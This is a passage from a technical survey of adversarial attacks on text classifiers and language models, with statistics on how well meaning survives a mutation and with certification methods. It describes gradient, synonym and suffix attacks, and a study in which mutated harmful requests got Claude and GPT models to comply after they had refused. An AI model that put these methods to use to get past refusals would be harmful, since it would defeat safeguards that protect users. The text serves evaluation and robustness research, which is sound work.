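A tester with access to a model's parameters can avoid most of these queries. HotFlip, from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacks a classifier that reads single characters. The classifier represents each character as a row of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the character. Changing the letter $a$ to $b$ at position $i$ moves the 1, and the gradient of the loss $J$ gives an estimate of the effect:

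$$\Delta J\approx\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

HotFlip uses one forward and one backward pass to estimate how much every possible letter substitution would change the loss. For a text of 100 letters, trying each substitution separately would take 2,500 forward passes. The estimate is approximate because it assumes that the loss changes linearly. HotFlip therefore keeps several promising sequences of edits at once and recalculates the gradients after each edit. In one news item, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%.

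HotFlip fooled the character-level classifier on 98% of the test items. For a word-level classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only one or two replacements, each with a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original word. Under these limits, they found only 41 successful examples, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had got right. The model and task also differed, but the contrast suggests that an attack's success rate depends heavily on which edits it may use.

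The same experiments show why surviving one attack is weak evidence of robustness. Ebrahimi and colleagues retrained their classifier on examples from a faster, cruder version of HotFlip, and the full version still fooled it 69% of the time. Morris and colleagues trained a small LSTM on TextFooler's examples, which raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 2.2% to 29.6% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered text from 77.3% to 61.9%.

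### Search on newer models

Greedy ranking still works against larger models that return a probability for each label. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, combined it with WordNet synonyms to attack Llama 3, Meta's openly available language model, on IMDB. The attack succeeded on 98% of the reviews the model had classified correctly, with an average of 430 queries and 7% of the words changed. They did not limit the number of changed words, and their replacement step tries every synonym WordNet offers, so some of the successful edits may be invalid.

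Belde and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the number of queries needed to rank words. Their best method removes whole sentences to find the most influential one, then ranks only the words within it. This reduced the average number of queries from 425 to 362 for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. It did not reduce the number for Llama 3, where the alternative that used the fewest queries still needed 415.

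Another way to save queries is to train the attacker in advance. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small add-on to BERT that proposes replacement tokens. The attacker is rewarded for lowering the target's confidence and for keeping the text similar. Against BERT classifiers that predict whether one sentence follows from another, it reduced accuracy to about 2% within 20 queries. One successful edit replaced the full stop after "people" with a "g". The 20 queries exclude those used in training, so the method saves queries overall only when someone attacks the same target many times.

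The older attacks succeed less often against some newer classifiers. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tests an evaluator of long answers built on ModernBERT, a more recent relative of BERT. DeepWordBug changed the evaluator's verdict in 25% of cases and TextFooler in 15.6%. The texts and the task differ from those of the original experiments, so the newer model's design may not be the only reason for the lower success rates.

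Chat models pose a further problem because many return text without probabilities, and an answer can be wrong in many ways. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) therefore used a second language model as a judge in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*. They gave each model a question together with documents containing the answer, and changed only the question. They counted an attack as successful if the answer no longer agreed with the documents and the judge found that the changed question kept its original meaning.

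Sharma and colleagues compared word replacement with whole-sentence rephrasing on five open models of up to eight billion parameters. A search over synonyms spoiled at most 11% of the answers that had been faithful to the documents, and gradient-guided word replacement spoiled at most 27%. A search over rephrasings spoiled between 15% and 61%, depending on the model and dataset. The gap is probably due to the limited supply of acceptable synonyms, although the researchers also simplified the synonym search by switching off its genetic algorithm. The choice of target doesn't explain the gap, because all three searches pushed the model towards the reply "Unable to answer".

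Appending no more than three tokens to the question made 53% to 64% of Llama 3.1 8B's faithful answers unfaithful. Sharma and colleagues treat such a suffix as preserving the question's meaning because it adds no information.

The rephrasing search also worked against commercial models, using only their text output. It made 70% of the faithful answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, unfaithful on the FaithEval dataset, but only about 25% on the other two datasets. FaithEval deliberately supplies false documents, so a model that reverts to the true answer counts as failing. The lower figure is probably a better guide to ordinary use. Each result is based on 100 questions.

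### Mutation guided by attribution

Attribution methods estimate how much each word contributed to a model's output. Chen and Besenk used them to decide which word to mutate in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026). Of the three methods they compared, the most effective was occlusion, which hides each word and measures the change in the output. TextFooler and BERT-Attack rank words in essentially the same way. A language model then removed the top word or weakened it, for example by changing "superb" to "good", and automatic checks rejected results that changed the meaning or read unnaturally.

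The tested models were small, with at most about 500 million parameters, and were fine-tuned to classify film reviews, news and software bug reports. After the checks, 4.63% of the mutations guided by occlusion changed the prediction, compared with 3.91% when the word was chosen at random. The difference is statistically reliable but far smaller than in Jin and colleagues' comparison, perhaps because each mutation here targets only one word. Using a language model to edit the word made a larger difference. Across both ways of choosing the word, its edits exposed failures in 4.27% of cases, compared with 1.48% for plain deletion, though each edit took about 4.7 seconds instead of 0.2.

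The validity checks changed the results more than the guidance did. On film reviews, deleting the word that occlusion ranked highest changed 17.57% of DistilBERT's predictions, but only 1.71% remained after filtering. Search results need stricter validity checks than random mutations do, because a search selects for edits that change the output, and changing the text's meaning is an easy way to do that.

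### Certifying with intervals

Interval bound propagation calculates a range of outputs wide enough to cover all the permitted edits at once, rather than searching for one bad edit.

Consider a toy classifier that gives each word a score, adds the scores and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. The review is "gripping story, clumsy ending", and the tester permits these substitutes:

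| Word | Permitted versions and scores | Range |
|---|---|---|
| gripping | gripping 2.0, absorbing 1.6, tense 0.9 | 0.9 to 2.0 |
| story | story 0.1, tale 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| clumsy | clumsy −0.6, awkward −0.8 | −0.8 to −0.6 |
| ending | ending 0.0 | 0.0 |

Adding the lowest scores gives 0.2, and adding the highest gives 1.6. Every version's total must therefore be above zero, so this one calculation proves that the classifier calls all 12 positive. The computation grows with the number of words, not the number of combinations, so Jia and colleagues could use the method on film reviews with far too many permitted versions to test one by one.

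In a real network, each word is a vector, and the method draws a box around the vectors of all its permitted substitutes. It then passes the box through the network layer by layer. For a layer that computes $Wz+b$ from an input $z$ between $\underline{z}$ and $\overline{z}$, the limits of the output are

$$W^{+}\underline{z}+W^{-}\overline{z}+b\qquad\text{and}\qquad W^{+}\overline{z}+W^{-}\underline{z}+b$$

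where $W^{+}$ contains the positive weights and $W^{-}$ the negative ones. If the correct label's lowest possible score at the end exceeds every other label's highest possible score, no combination of permitted substitutes can change the prediction.

The ranges are safe but often too wide, because the method doesn't account for two numbers depending on the same input. Suppose a network computes $u=z$ and $v=z$ and then subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but if $z$ lies between 1 and 3, the method treats $u$ and $v$ as independent and gives a range from −2 to 2. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer, so a robust network may fail to get a certificate. Jia and colleagues dealt with this by training their classifiers to keep the ranges narrow, which isn't possible for a model that somebody else has already trained.

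### Certifying with random votes

Randomised smoothing needs only a model's outputs. It makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each one and takes the majority label. SAFER makes these copies by replacing each word with a random choice from a list of synonyms.

The guarantee comes from overlap. If an attacker changes "doctor" to "physician", the two words have mostly the same synonyms, so the random copies made from the two texts are mostly the same too. Suppose a share $p$ of the votes goes to the winning label, all lists are equally long, and each changed word shares at least a fraction $o$ of its list with the original. After $R$ substitutions, the winning label still gets at least this share of the votes:

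$$p-(1-o^{R})$$

With $p=0.9$ and $o=0.8$, two substitutions leave at least $0.9-0.36=0.54$, still a majority. With three, the lower bound falls to 0.412, so the certificate covers only two substitutions. The certificate applies to the voting procedure, not to a single run of the model. Because the tester estimates $p$ from a sample, the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

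A similar argument works for edit distance. Suppose the procedure deletes each character independently with probability $q$. If the deletions remove every edited character, the same text remains from the original and mutated versions. After $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions, the winning label keeps at least $p-(1-q^{r})$ of the votes.

Even if the vote is unanimous, this guarantee covers a single edit only when $q$ is above one half, so the model has to vote on texts that have lost more than half their characters. With $q=0.9$ the certificate can cover up to six edits, but only about nine of the doctor prompt's 88 characters would survive, too few to work out how many patients the doctor sees. A classifier might still recognise the topic of a long article from a tenth of its characters.

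### Why certificates rarely fit generated text

Both methods suit classifiers with a few fixed labels. A language model that writes an explanation has no single score to bound and no obvious majority to count, since two correct explanations may share hardly a sentence. Each token it generates also becomes part of the input for the next, so a certificate for the whole answer would have to cover every step and, wherever the wording could differ, every possible continuation.

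Interval methods also work poorly on typos because they compare texts position by position, and a typo can turn one token into three and shift everything after it. Smoothing avoids this but may need thousands of model calls for each prompt. Certification is more realistic when the answer is a single letter or a yes or no, although the heavy computation and loose bounds remain.

A certificate's value also depends on which edits are permitted. If "hour" could become "minute", a certificate for the doctor prompt would guarantee a wrong answer to the changed question.

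### What 300 successes in a row establish

Without a certificate, testers can still put a limit on how often random mutations cause failures. Suppose a mutation drawn at random makes the model fail with probability $p$. The probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

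$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For $n=300$ this is 0.99%, so a tester who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering this limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no failures. If one of the 300 trials fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

The result holds only for the distribution that produced the mutations. Testing 300 random keyboard errors doesn't limit the failure rate for synonym substitutions, or for keyboard errors that occur twice as often. If all 300 mutations come from one prompt, the result applies only to that prompt. Generalizing to other prompts of that kind requires a random sample of them, such as 300 prompts mutated once each. Ten mutations of each of 30 prompts don't count as 300 independent trials, because a fragile prompt is likely to fail several times.

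A model with a low failure rate can still have a bad worst case. In a prompt of 100 letters, a rate just below 1% could mean that 24 of the 2,500 possible single-letter substitutions make the model fail, and a search could find them. With so few possibilities, it may be better to test them all. If the model passes every test and its noise floor is zero, this would prove that no single substitution causes a failure.

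## Do mutated prompts keep their meaning? Human and automatic checks

A wrong answer to a mutated prompt counts against the model only if the edit left the correct answer unchanged. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, distinguish four things that an attacker may want from an edit. The text should keep its meaning, gain no grammatical errors, stay within a small edit distance of the original, and look as if nobody had altered it. Prompt testing adds a fifth, that the correct answer and the information needed to find it survive. The doctor prompt shows how easily these come apart:

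| Edit | Same meaning | Grammatical | Small edit | Looks unmodified | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "7 patients" becomes "9 patients" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "busy" becomes "young" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "sees" becomes "see" | Yes | No | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| "sees" becomes "seeth" | Yes | Yes, in older English | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Each hour, 7 patients are seen by a busy doctor." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

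An invariance test needs only the last column. A mutation that preserves the meaning usually preserves the correct answer too, but Morris and colleagues give an exception. If the task is to decide whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but may change the correct label.

Whether the other requirements matter depends on the purpose. Correct grammar, for example, is necessary for someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a detector but not for a tester imitating hurried typing.

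### Asking people whether the meaning survived

Morris and colleagues tested whether two of the synonym attacks described earlier, TextFooler and the genetic-algorithm attack, preserve meaning as they are supposed to. For each combination of attack and dataset, they drew 100 successful examples at random and showed each to ten crowdworkers. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

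The researchers set the threshold at 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". These averages are rough because the judges often disagreed. On average, only about five of the ten chose the most common rating.

LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, also found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make, such as "a" or "an" before a plural, which rose from 20 cases to 294 across 3,115 examples. Judges shown a shuffled mix of original and altered film-review sentences told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

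Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search method but tightened its limits until people agreed that the meaning survived. They asked workers about pairs of words and set the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its substitute at 0.9. Jin and colleagues, who designed TextFooler, report using 0.7, while Morris and colleagues give the old limit as 0.5. To set the limit on sentence similarity, Morris and colleagues generated examples at five values from 0.95 to 0.99, collected ratings for 100 examples at each, and chose 0.98. They also rejected any edit that added an error according to LanguageTool.

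| Dataset | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset. The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop. Without it, the attack succeeded on 53% to 87% of texts, whereas removing the grammar checker raised the success rate by less than two percentage points.

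The experiment shows that TextFooler's reported success rates depended on edits that people, on average, wouldn't accept. It doesn't show that more than 80% of the successes were invalid. A similarity limit of 0.9 leaves few substitutes for any word and probably rejects some good synonyms, so part of the fall in the success rate comes from having fewer edits to try.

TextFooler had reported higher success rates than the genetic attack because it used looser limits. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same limits, the genetic one succeeded slightly more often (12.0% against 10.6% under the strict limits, and 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose ones).

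### Why earlier studies reported better results

Jin and colleagues had reached a much more favourable conclusion in their own human study. Two judges rated each altered sentence as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0) to the original. The average score was 0.91 for 100 short film reviews and 0.86 for 100 sentence pairs.

Morris and colleagues think the wording of the question explains much of this. People tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when their meanings differ. In one of their examples, TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable". The two sentences share most of their words, so people would tend to call them similar, but a judge asked whether the change preserved the meaning will probably look harder at "hardly" and "just".

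This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Morris and colleagues do not report figures for both questions on the same examples, and the studies also used different judges, rating scales and target models.

A third way to check an edit is to have people do the task. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *AdvExpander*, gave crowdworkers 200 of TextFooler's altered texts from each of two datasets and compared their majority answers with the official labels. On IMDB film reviews, accuracy fell from 88.0% on the originals to 84.0% on the altered texts. On pairs of questions from the website Quora, where the task is to decide whether both mean the same thing, it fell from 85.0% to 71.5%. Shao and colleagues mostly blame bad synonyms, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer".

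The gap between the datasets makes sense because a long review expresses its sentiment many times, so one bad synonym rarely reverses it. A comparison of two questions can depend on a single word. Jin and colleagues noticed the same problem with sentence pairs. A sentence about a running kid entails "A kid is running" but not "A girl is running", so an attack that replaces "kid" with "girl" changes the correct answer from "entailment" to "neutral". If the model also changes its answer to "neutral", the test counts that correct answer as an error.

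### Can people write better substitutions?

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues tested whether people choose better synonyms than algorithms do. They asked 43 crowdworkers to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing single words in film reviews while preserving meaning and grammar. The workers saw which words mattered most to the classifier and how its prediction changed after each attempt. A separate group then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the edited reviews.

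The workers fooled the classifier on 48.8% of 170 reviews, down from 86% in an earlier round that didn't require them to preserve meaning and grammar. Even with the requirement, only 58% of their successful edits kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% of TextFooler's and 82% to 86% of those from three other algorithms. The workers therefore produced a successful edit that kept the sentiment for only about a quarter of the reviews. In most comparisons, their edits were no more or less natural than the algorithms'.

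People needed far fewer queries than TextFooler. Among successful edits that kept the sentiment, human edits took an average of 10.9 queries and TextFooler's took 515, although the human figure leaves out the queries used to work out which words mattered.

TextFooler's 93% and the poor ratings that Morris and colleagues collected measure different things, though they seem hard to reconcile. In one review from the study by Mozes and colleagues, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen" to "one of the neatest". Readers still gave the review the most negative rating possible, presumably because the rest of it was scathing. The edit reversed the meaning of the phrase but preserved the label. It is therefore valid by the task-based criterion, and the classifier's error is real, but the same substitution would be invalid if the task were to identify the reviewer's opinion of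 the film's pace.

The human edits also show the selection effect described earlier for automatic searches. Of the edits that fooled the classifier, 58% kept the sentiment, compared with 90% of those that failed. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) used human ratings to compare attack methods and concluded that all of them sacrificed some sentiment preservation to fool the classifier, which they call a way to "cheat".

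### What each automatic filter misses

Nobody can ask ten people about every mutated prompt, so most testers rely on automatic filters. Each measures something related to validity.

Word-embedding filters accept a substitute if its vector is close to that of the original word. Counter-fitting moves the vectors of many antonyms apart, but not all. In one film review, TextFooler replaced "impossible" with "conceivable". The comparison also ignores context, so "mechanised" can pass as a synonym in a job title.

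A sentence encoder converts a whole text into one vector, and the filter compares the vectors before and after the edit. Adding "not" to a long prompt changes only one word, so the similarity may stay high even though the answer has reversed. For example, the change from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" passed TextFooler's encoder check. Jin and colleagues also found that their encoder was less sensitive to changes of meaning in texts of under 20 words, and many questions are that short.

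Part-of-speech matching, such as requiring a noun to replace a noun, prevents some broken sentences but still allows swaps that change the meaning, such as "minute" for "hour". It can also miss grammatical errors. TextFooler replaced "biking" with "motorcycle" because "biking" can be a noun or a verb, producing "A man with headphones is motorcycle".

Grammar checkers such as LanguageTool apply rules about form, so they would miss a mutation that changes "7 patients" to "9 patients". They would probably flag "doctro", which most readers can recognize as "doctor". A grammar filter therefore tends to reject the character-level mutations that the tester wants to keep.

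Acceptability classifiers are trained on people's judgements of whether sentences sound right. Xu and colleagues found that one based on BERT rated strings resembling word salad as very acceptable. They switched to sentence probabilities from a language model, which agreed better with human ratings of fluency.

**Perplexity.** This measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$ it is

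$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)$$

A typo usually raises perplexity, and so does a rare but correct synonym. Replacing "hour" with "minute" changes the meaning but may hardly change perplexity. The effect of an edit also depends on the prompt's length. If an edit makes one token 1,000 times less likely and leaves the other probabilities unchanged, the perplexity of a prompt of $n$ tokens rises by a factor of $1000^{1/n}$, which is 2.15 for 9 tokens and 1.47 for 18. A filter that rejects anything above twice the original perplexity would reject this edit only in the shorter prompt.

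**Language-model judges.** Testers can use a language model to judge whether the correct answer has changed between the two prompts, which is much closer to what they want to know. In 2020, Xu and colleagues argued that only people could decide whether a label was still correct after an edit. Current models make that less certain, but a judge may miss the same errors as the model that made the edit. Romanou and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o both to write and to judge their paraphrases, though they also had people check them.

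### Four checks in a current pipeline

Combining filters helps only if they miss different things. LEST, the framework that Moshood and colleagues used to generate their mutations, applies four checks to each mutated version of a harmful request:

1. An acceptability classifier has to score the prompt at 0.5 or higher.
2. Its perplexity, measured with the small language model GPT-2, must be no more than twice that of the original request.
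3. Its embedding must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 to that of the original. Mutations that replace one social group with another skip this check, because they change the embedding on purpose.
4. Its character-level similarity to the original, and to the prompt it came from, must be no higher than 0.95.

Unlike the others, the last check removes edits that are too small. It uses the Ratcliff/Obershelp measure, which is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two texts. Swapping two letters of "doctor" in the 88-character doctor prompt leaves 87 matching characters, for a similarity of $174/176$, or 0.99, so LEST would discard this typo as a near-duplicate. Changing "an hour" to "a minute" gives 0.949 and just passes. That edit is also grammatical, predictable and on the same topic, so it would probably pass the other three checks, even though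 it changes the answer to 1,260.

LEST can mutate a prompt that it has already mutated, so changes accumulate. After generating the prompts, Moshood and colleagues selected a smaller set for testing. They raised the similarity limit to 0.85 and considered the most heavily mutated prompts first. They also required a Jaccard distance of at least 0.40 from the original and from every other selected version of it. This distance is the share of all distinct words in two texts that appear in only one of them:

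$$J=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The doctor prompt has 16 distinct words. Replacing four of them with new ones leaves 12 of 20 words in common, so the proportion not shared is 0.40. The rule therefore keeps a version only if at least about a quarter of its vocabulary is new. This makes the test set more varied but favours prompts that have moved further from the original request.

The final set contained 1,836 prompts. Three researchers checked a sample of 150 and found that 89.3% kept the harmful intent. Only 66% were understandable by their standard, so many confusing prompts had passed the grammar and perplexity checks.

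The researchers then sent the prompts to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Three automatic classifiers voted on whether each response was a refusal, and flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but complied with a mutated version. The researchers reviewed all of them. Only 88 of the mutated prompts (28.2%) clearly kept the harmful intent, while 159 clearly did not and the rest were unclear or disputed. Many of the flagged responses weren't really compliant either. Only 19 cases had both a valid prompt and a response that provided what the harmful request asked for.

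### Why failures need their own check

The difference between 89.3% and 28.2% is the same selection effect that appeared in the human-written film reviews, and it can arise without any search. If an edit removes the harmful intent from a request, a model that complies is behaving correctly, but the test records a failure. Let $V$ mean that the prompt is valid and $F$ that the test records a failure. By Bayes' rule,

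$$P(V\mid F)=\frac{P(F\mid V)\,P(V)}{P(F\mid V)\,P(V)+P(F\mid \bar V)\,P(\bar V)}$$

Suppose 90% of mutated prompts are valid, and the test records a failure on 3% of the valid ones and 60% of the invalid ones. Valid prompts with recorded failures then make up 2.7% of all mutated prompts, and invalid ones make up 6%, so only 31% of the recorded failures involve a valid prompt. These numbers are invented, but the result is close to what Moshood and colleagues found.

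When real failures are rare, a high validity rate in a random sample is therefore weak evidence that the apparent failures came from valid prompts. This problem gets worse as models improve, because $P(F\mid V)$ shrinks while invalid prompts continue to produce apparent failures. Checking matters most for the failures, and checking only those takes less work than checking the whole set. However, Moshood and colleagues reviewed only the cases that the classifiers had flagged, so they may have missed real failures that the classifiers labelled as refusals.

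### Two validity figures that measure different things

In the PromptRobust survey, at least 85% of participants accepted the mutated instructions. For Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues found that 99.8% of the cases they checked kept all the crucial information. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a percentage of participants and the second is a percentage of cases.

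The PromptRobust figure is a share of people, while the Brittlebench figure is a share of cases. "Acceptable" is also a looser standard than keeping the information needed for the answer. For example, most people would probably accept changing "Decide whether this review is positive or negative" to "Decide whether this review is favourable or hostile", but a model that follows the new instruction may answer "hostile" when the answer key says "negative". PromptRobust also used searches that favour damaging edits, whereas most of Brittlebench's mutations follow fixed rules.

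Brittlebench's check comes closer to what an invariance test needs. A language model judged 100 examples of each kind of mutation on each benchmark. Three expert annotators also labelled 35 examples per benchmark of each of the four kinds that seemed most likely to cause trouble: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words.

If 0.2% of the mutated prompts are invalid, they can lower the average score by at most about 0.2 percentage points, even if the model gets all of them wrong. That is much smaller than the roughly 2% drop that typos cause in Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score. However, the 0.2% is an average over all kinds of mutation, so one kind could produce a larger share of invalid prompts.

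Changes in meaning are a bigger concern for PromptRobust. If even a few percent of its instructions changed the task, each one could spoil the answers to a whole batch of samples. The survey can't rule this out, because people can find an instruction acceptable without noticing that the task has changed slightly. For AdvGLUE, a stricter benchmark in this respect, people filtered the altered texts before they were used.

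### Typos are easier to repair than synonyms

Misspelling a word looks worse than replacing it with a synonym, but is usually less likely to change the prompt's meaning. Someone who reads "A busy doctro sees 7 patients" notices the mistake, knows what the writer meant and still answers 21. Morris and colleagues accept misspellings on the grounds that the meaning survives if readers can correct them.

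A bad synonym leaves no visible error for the reader to correct. "A busy doctor sees 7 patients a minute" is odd but clear, and anyone who sees only that version of the question will answer 1,260. Typos that produce another real word or number cause the same problem, so protecting numerals and negations from mutation does more to keep prompts valid than a grammar checker would.

The two kinds of mutation therefore need different human checks. For typos, it is enough to show people the mutated prompt alone and see whether they reach the original answer, which also catches words too damaged to recognise. For synonyms, this method reveals a changed answer only if the tester compares people's answers with the answer key, and it can miss a changed question that happens to have the same answer. Showing both versions side by side catches more of these changes if judges are asked whether the correct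 answer is still the same, rather than whether the texts are similar. In a directional test, judges would have to confirm the new answer instead.

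## Adversarial text benchmarks and the move from samples to instructions

Checking mutated texts by hand takes a lot of work, so it makes sense to do it once and reuse the results. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) took this approach with AdvGLUE, a benchmark of altered texts. It draws on five tasks from GLUE, a widely used collection of language understanding tests. One task is to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences, another is to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing, and the other three test whether one text answers or follows from another. AdvGLUE alters the samples in these tasks, while PromptRobust, two years later, altered the instruction that precedes them.

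### Building AdvGLUE

Wang and colleagues combined 14 sources of difficult examples. Five are word-level attacks, including TextBugger, TextFooler and BERT-Attack. Another five are sentence-level attacks, which rewrite sentences or add distracting text. The remaining four are sets of examples that people wrote, or generated from templates, to expose weaknesses.

The automatic attacks need a model to work against. Wang and colleagues used three surrogates, which stand in for the models that others would test later: BERT, its close relative RoBERTa, and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They then filtered the results in three steps:

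1. Keep an example only if it also fools the two surrogates that the attack didn't target.
2. Reject any word-level example that changes more than 15% of the words. For rewritten sentences, keep the ones that an automatic measure rates most similar to the original.
3. Show each remaining example to five crowdworkers. Keep it only if at least four agree on a label and that label matches the original.

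The 15% limit would allow two changed words in the 18-word doctor prompt. To qualify, the crowdworkers had to get at least 85% of 20 unaltered examples right.

Filtering removed about 90% of the generated examples. Some of these may have been valid, although Wang and colleagues describe them as invalid or ambiguous. The automatic steps removed 60% to 80% of the examples because they didn't transfer to the other surrogates or changed too many words, and an example that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may still be valid. Of the examples that reached the crowdworkers, 30% to 40% failed because people disagreed, and another 20% to 30% because the majority chose a different label. The crowdworkers therefore rejected roughly 50% to 70% of what they saw, which is still a poor result for attacks that are supposed to preserve meaning.

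Misspellings survived filtering best. On MNLI, one of the inference tasks, TextBugger fooled the surrogates on 69% of the texts they had classified correctly, and TextFooler on 62%. After filtering, these rates fell to 8.9% and 1.6%. This fits the earlier point that readers can repair a typo but not a bad synonym.

### Ingredients from StressTest and CheckList

Some of AdvGLUE's material comes from two older test suites. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, introduced StressTest after sorting the errors of a leading inference model by cause. The model tended to predict that one sentence followed from another if they shared many words, and that they contradicted each other if one contained "no" or "not". To exploit these habits, Naik and colleagues added statements that are always true, such as "and true is true" or "and false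 is not true". Joining a true statement to a sentence $p$ doesn't change its truth value:

$$p\wedge\text{True}=p$$

The relation between the two sentences therefore stays the same, but the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 47.2% with the first phrase and to 39.5% with the second, which contains the misleading "not". People did much better, and their labels matched the official ones 91% of the time for the first phrase.

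AdvGLUE takes a similar distraction from CheckList, which adds random web addresses and user names to the text. When Ribeiro and colleagues added these to messages about airlines, five sentiment classifiers changed 7.4% to 24.8% of their predictions, depending on the classifier. Wang and colleagues left both kinds of distraction out of the Quora task because extra text might affect whether two questions mean the same thing.

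AdvGLUE also borrows examples that aren't mutations. It takes number problems from StressTest, such as whether "Tim has 350 pounds of cement" implies that he has less than 750 pounds. It takes templates about negation and changes over time from CheckList, such as "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." These examples have no easier original that the model got right, so a wrong answer means that the model misunderstood the text, not that an edit confused it.

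Human-designed examples make up 747 of the 4,978 in the AdvGLUE test set, and they lower the scores. DeBERTa, the best of the original models, got 74.9% of the misspelled examples right but only 22.8% of those from ANLI, a dataset that people wrote to fool models. The overall score therefore mixes tolerance of small edits with reading comprehension, so the separate scores for each attack are more useful for testing mutations.

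### What the low scores measure

ELECTRA averaged 93.16 on GLUE but scored 41.69 on AdvGLUE. BERT fell from 85.76 to 33.68 and DeBERTa from 92.67 to 60.86. SMART, a training method intended to make models more robust, raised RoBERTa's AdvGLUE score from 50.21 to 53.71 but lowered BERT's from 33.68 to 30.29.

Scores on AdvGLUE are much lower than they would be on a random sample of valid edits, so they do not show that ELECTRA fails on most slightly altered texts. Apart from the distractions and the human-designed examples, the benchmark contains only texts that had already fooled all three surrogates. For any one attack and task, Wang and colleagues found a usable example for less than 11% of the texts that the surrogates had classified correctly, and the benchmark leaves out the rest.

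This selection probably also explains why some scores are worse than guessing. ELECTRA got 14.6% right on one version of MNLI, where guessing among three possible answers would get about 33%. The lower score suggests that ELECTRA makes the same mistakes as the surrogates, even though none of the attacks targeted it.

### AdvGLUE++ and newer targets

Larger models did better on the same texts. In *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, GPT-4's accuracy averaged 78.2% on AdvGLUE and 87.6% on the corresponding unaltered texts. GPT-3.5 averaged 67.4% and 79.1%. The best specialised model on AdvGLUE's public leaderboard was more accurate than either on unaltered texts (92.7%) but only 65.8% accurate on the altered ones. Warning GPT-4 that the input might contain typos or replaced synonyms made almost no difference.

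The scores may be better because the attacks had targeted BERT and RoBERTa, which work quite differently. AdvGLUE++ therefore repeats five word-level attacks against Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, three open chat models from 2023. The attacks now use the probability that the chat model assigns to each permitted answer instead of a classifier's label scores.

The new texts transferred well. GPT-4's average accuracy was 55.6% on those made against Alpaca, 59.0% on those against Vicuna and 63.3% on those against StableVicuna. GPT-3.5 scored between 49.2% and 59.7%.

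Invalid examples may account for part of this drop. The procedure for making AdvGLUE++ lists attacks and target models but no human filtering like AdvGLUE's. The Quora results look particularly suspicious. GPT-4 got 92% of AdvGLUE's filtered question pairs right but only 23% of the AdvGLUE++ pairs made against Alpaca, on a yes-or-no task where guessing gives about 50%. GPT-3.5 got 25% of the Alpaca pairs right. The human checks of TextFooler showed that a bad synonym often changes the correct answer in this task. Errors that the models share could also explain the low scores, but changed answers seem at least as likely.

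AdvGLUE++ remained in use. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses three of its tasks to test whether compressing a language model makes it less robust.

### One edit for a whole dataset

PromptRobust, first called PromptBench, applies many of the same attacks to the instruction. If $P$ is the instruction, $x$ a sample, $y$ its correct answer and $\mathcal{D}$ the dataset, Zhu and colleagues look for the edit $\delta$ that solves

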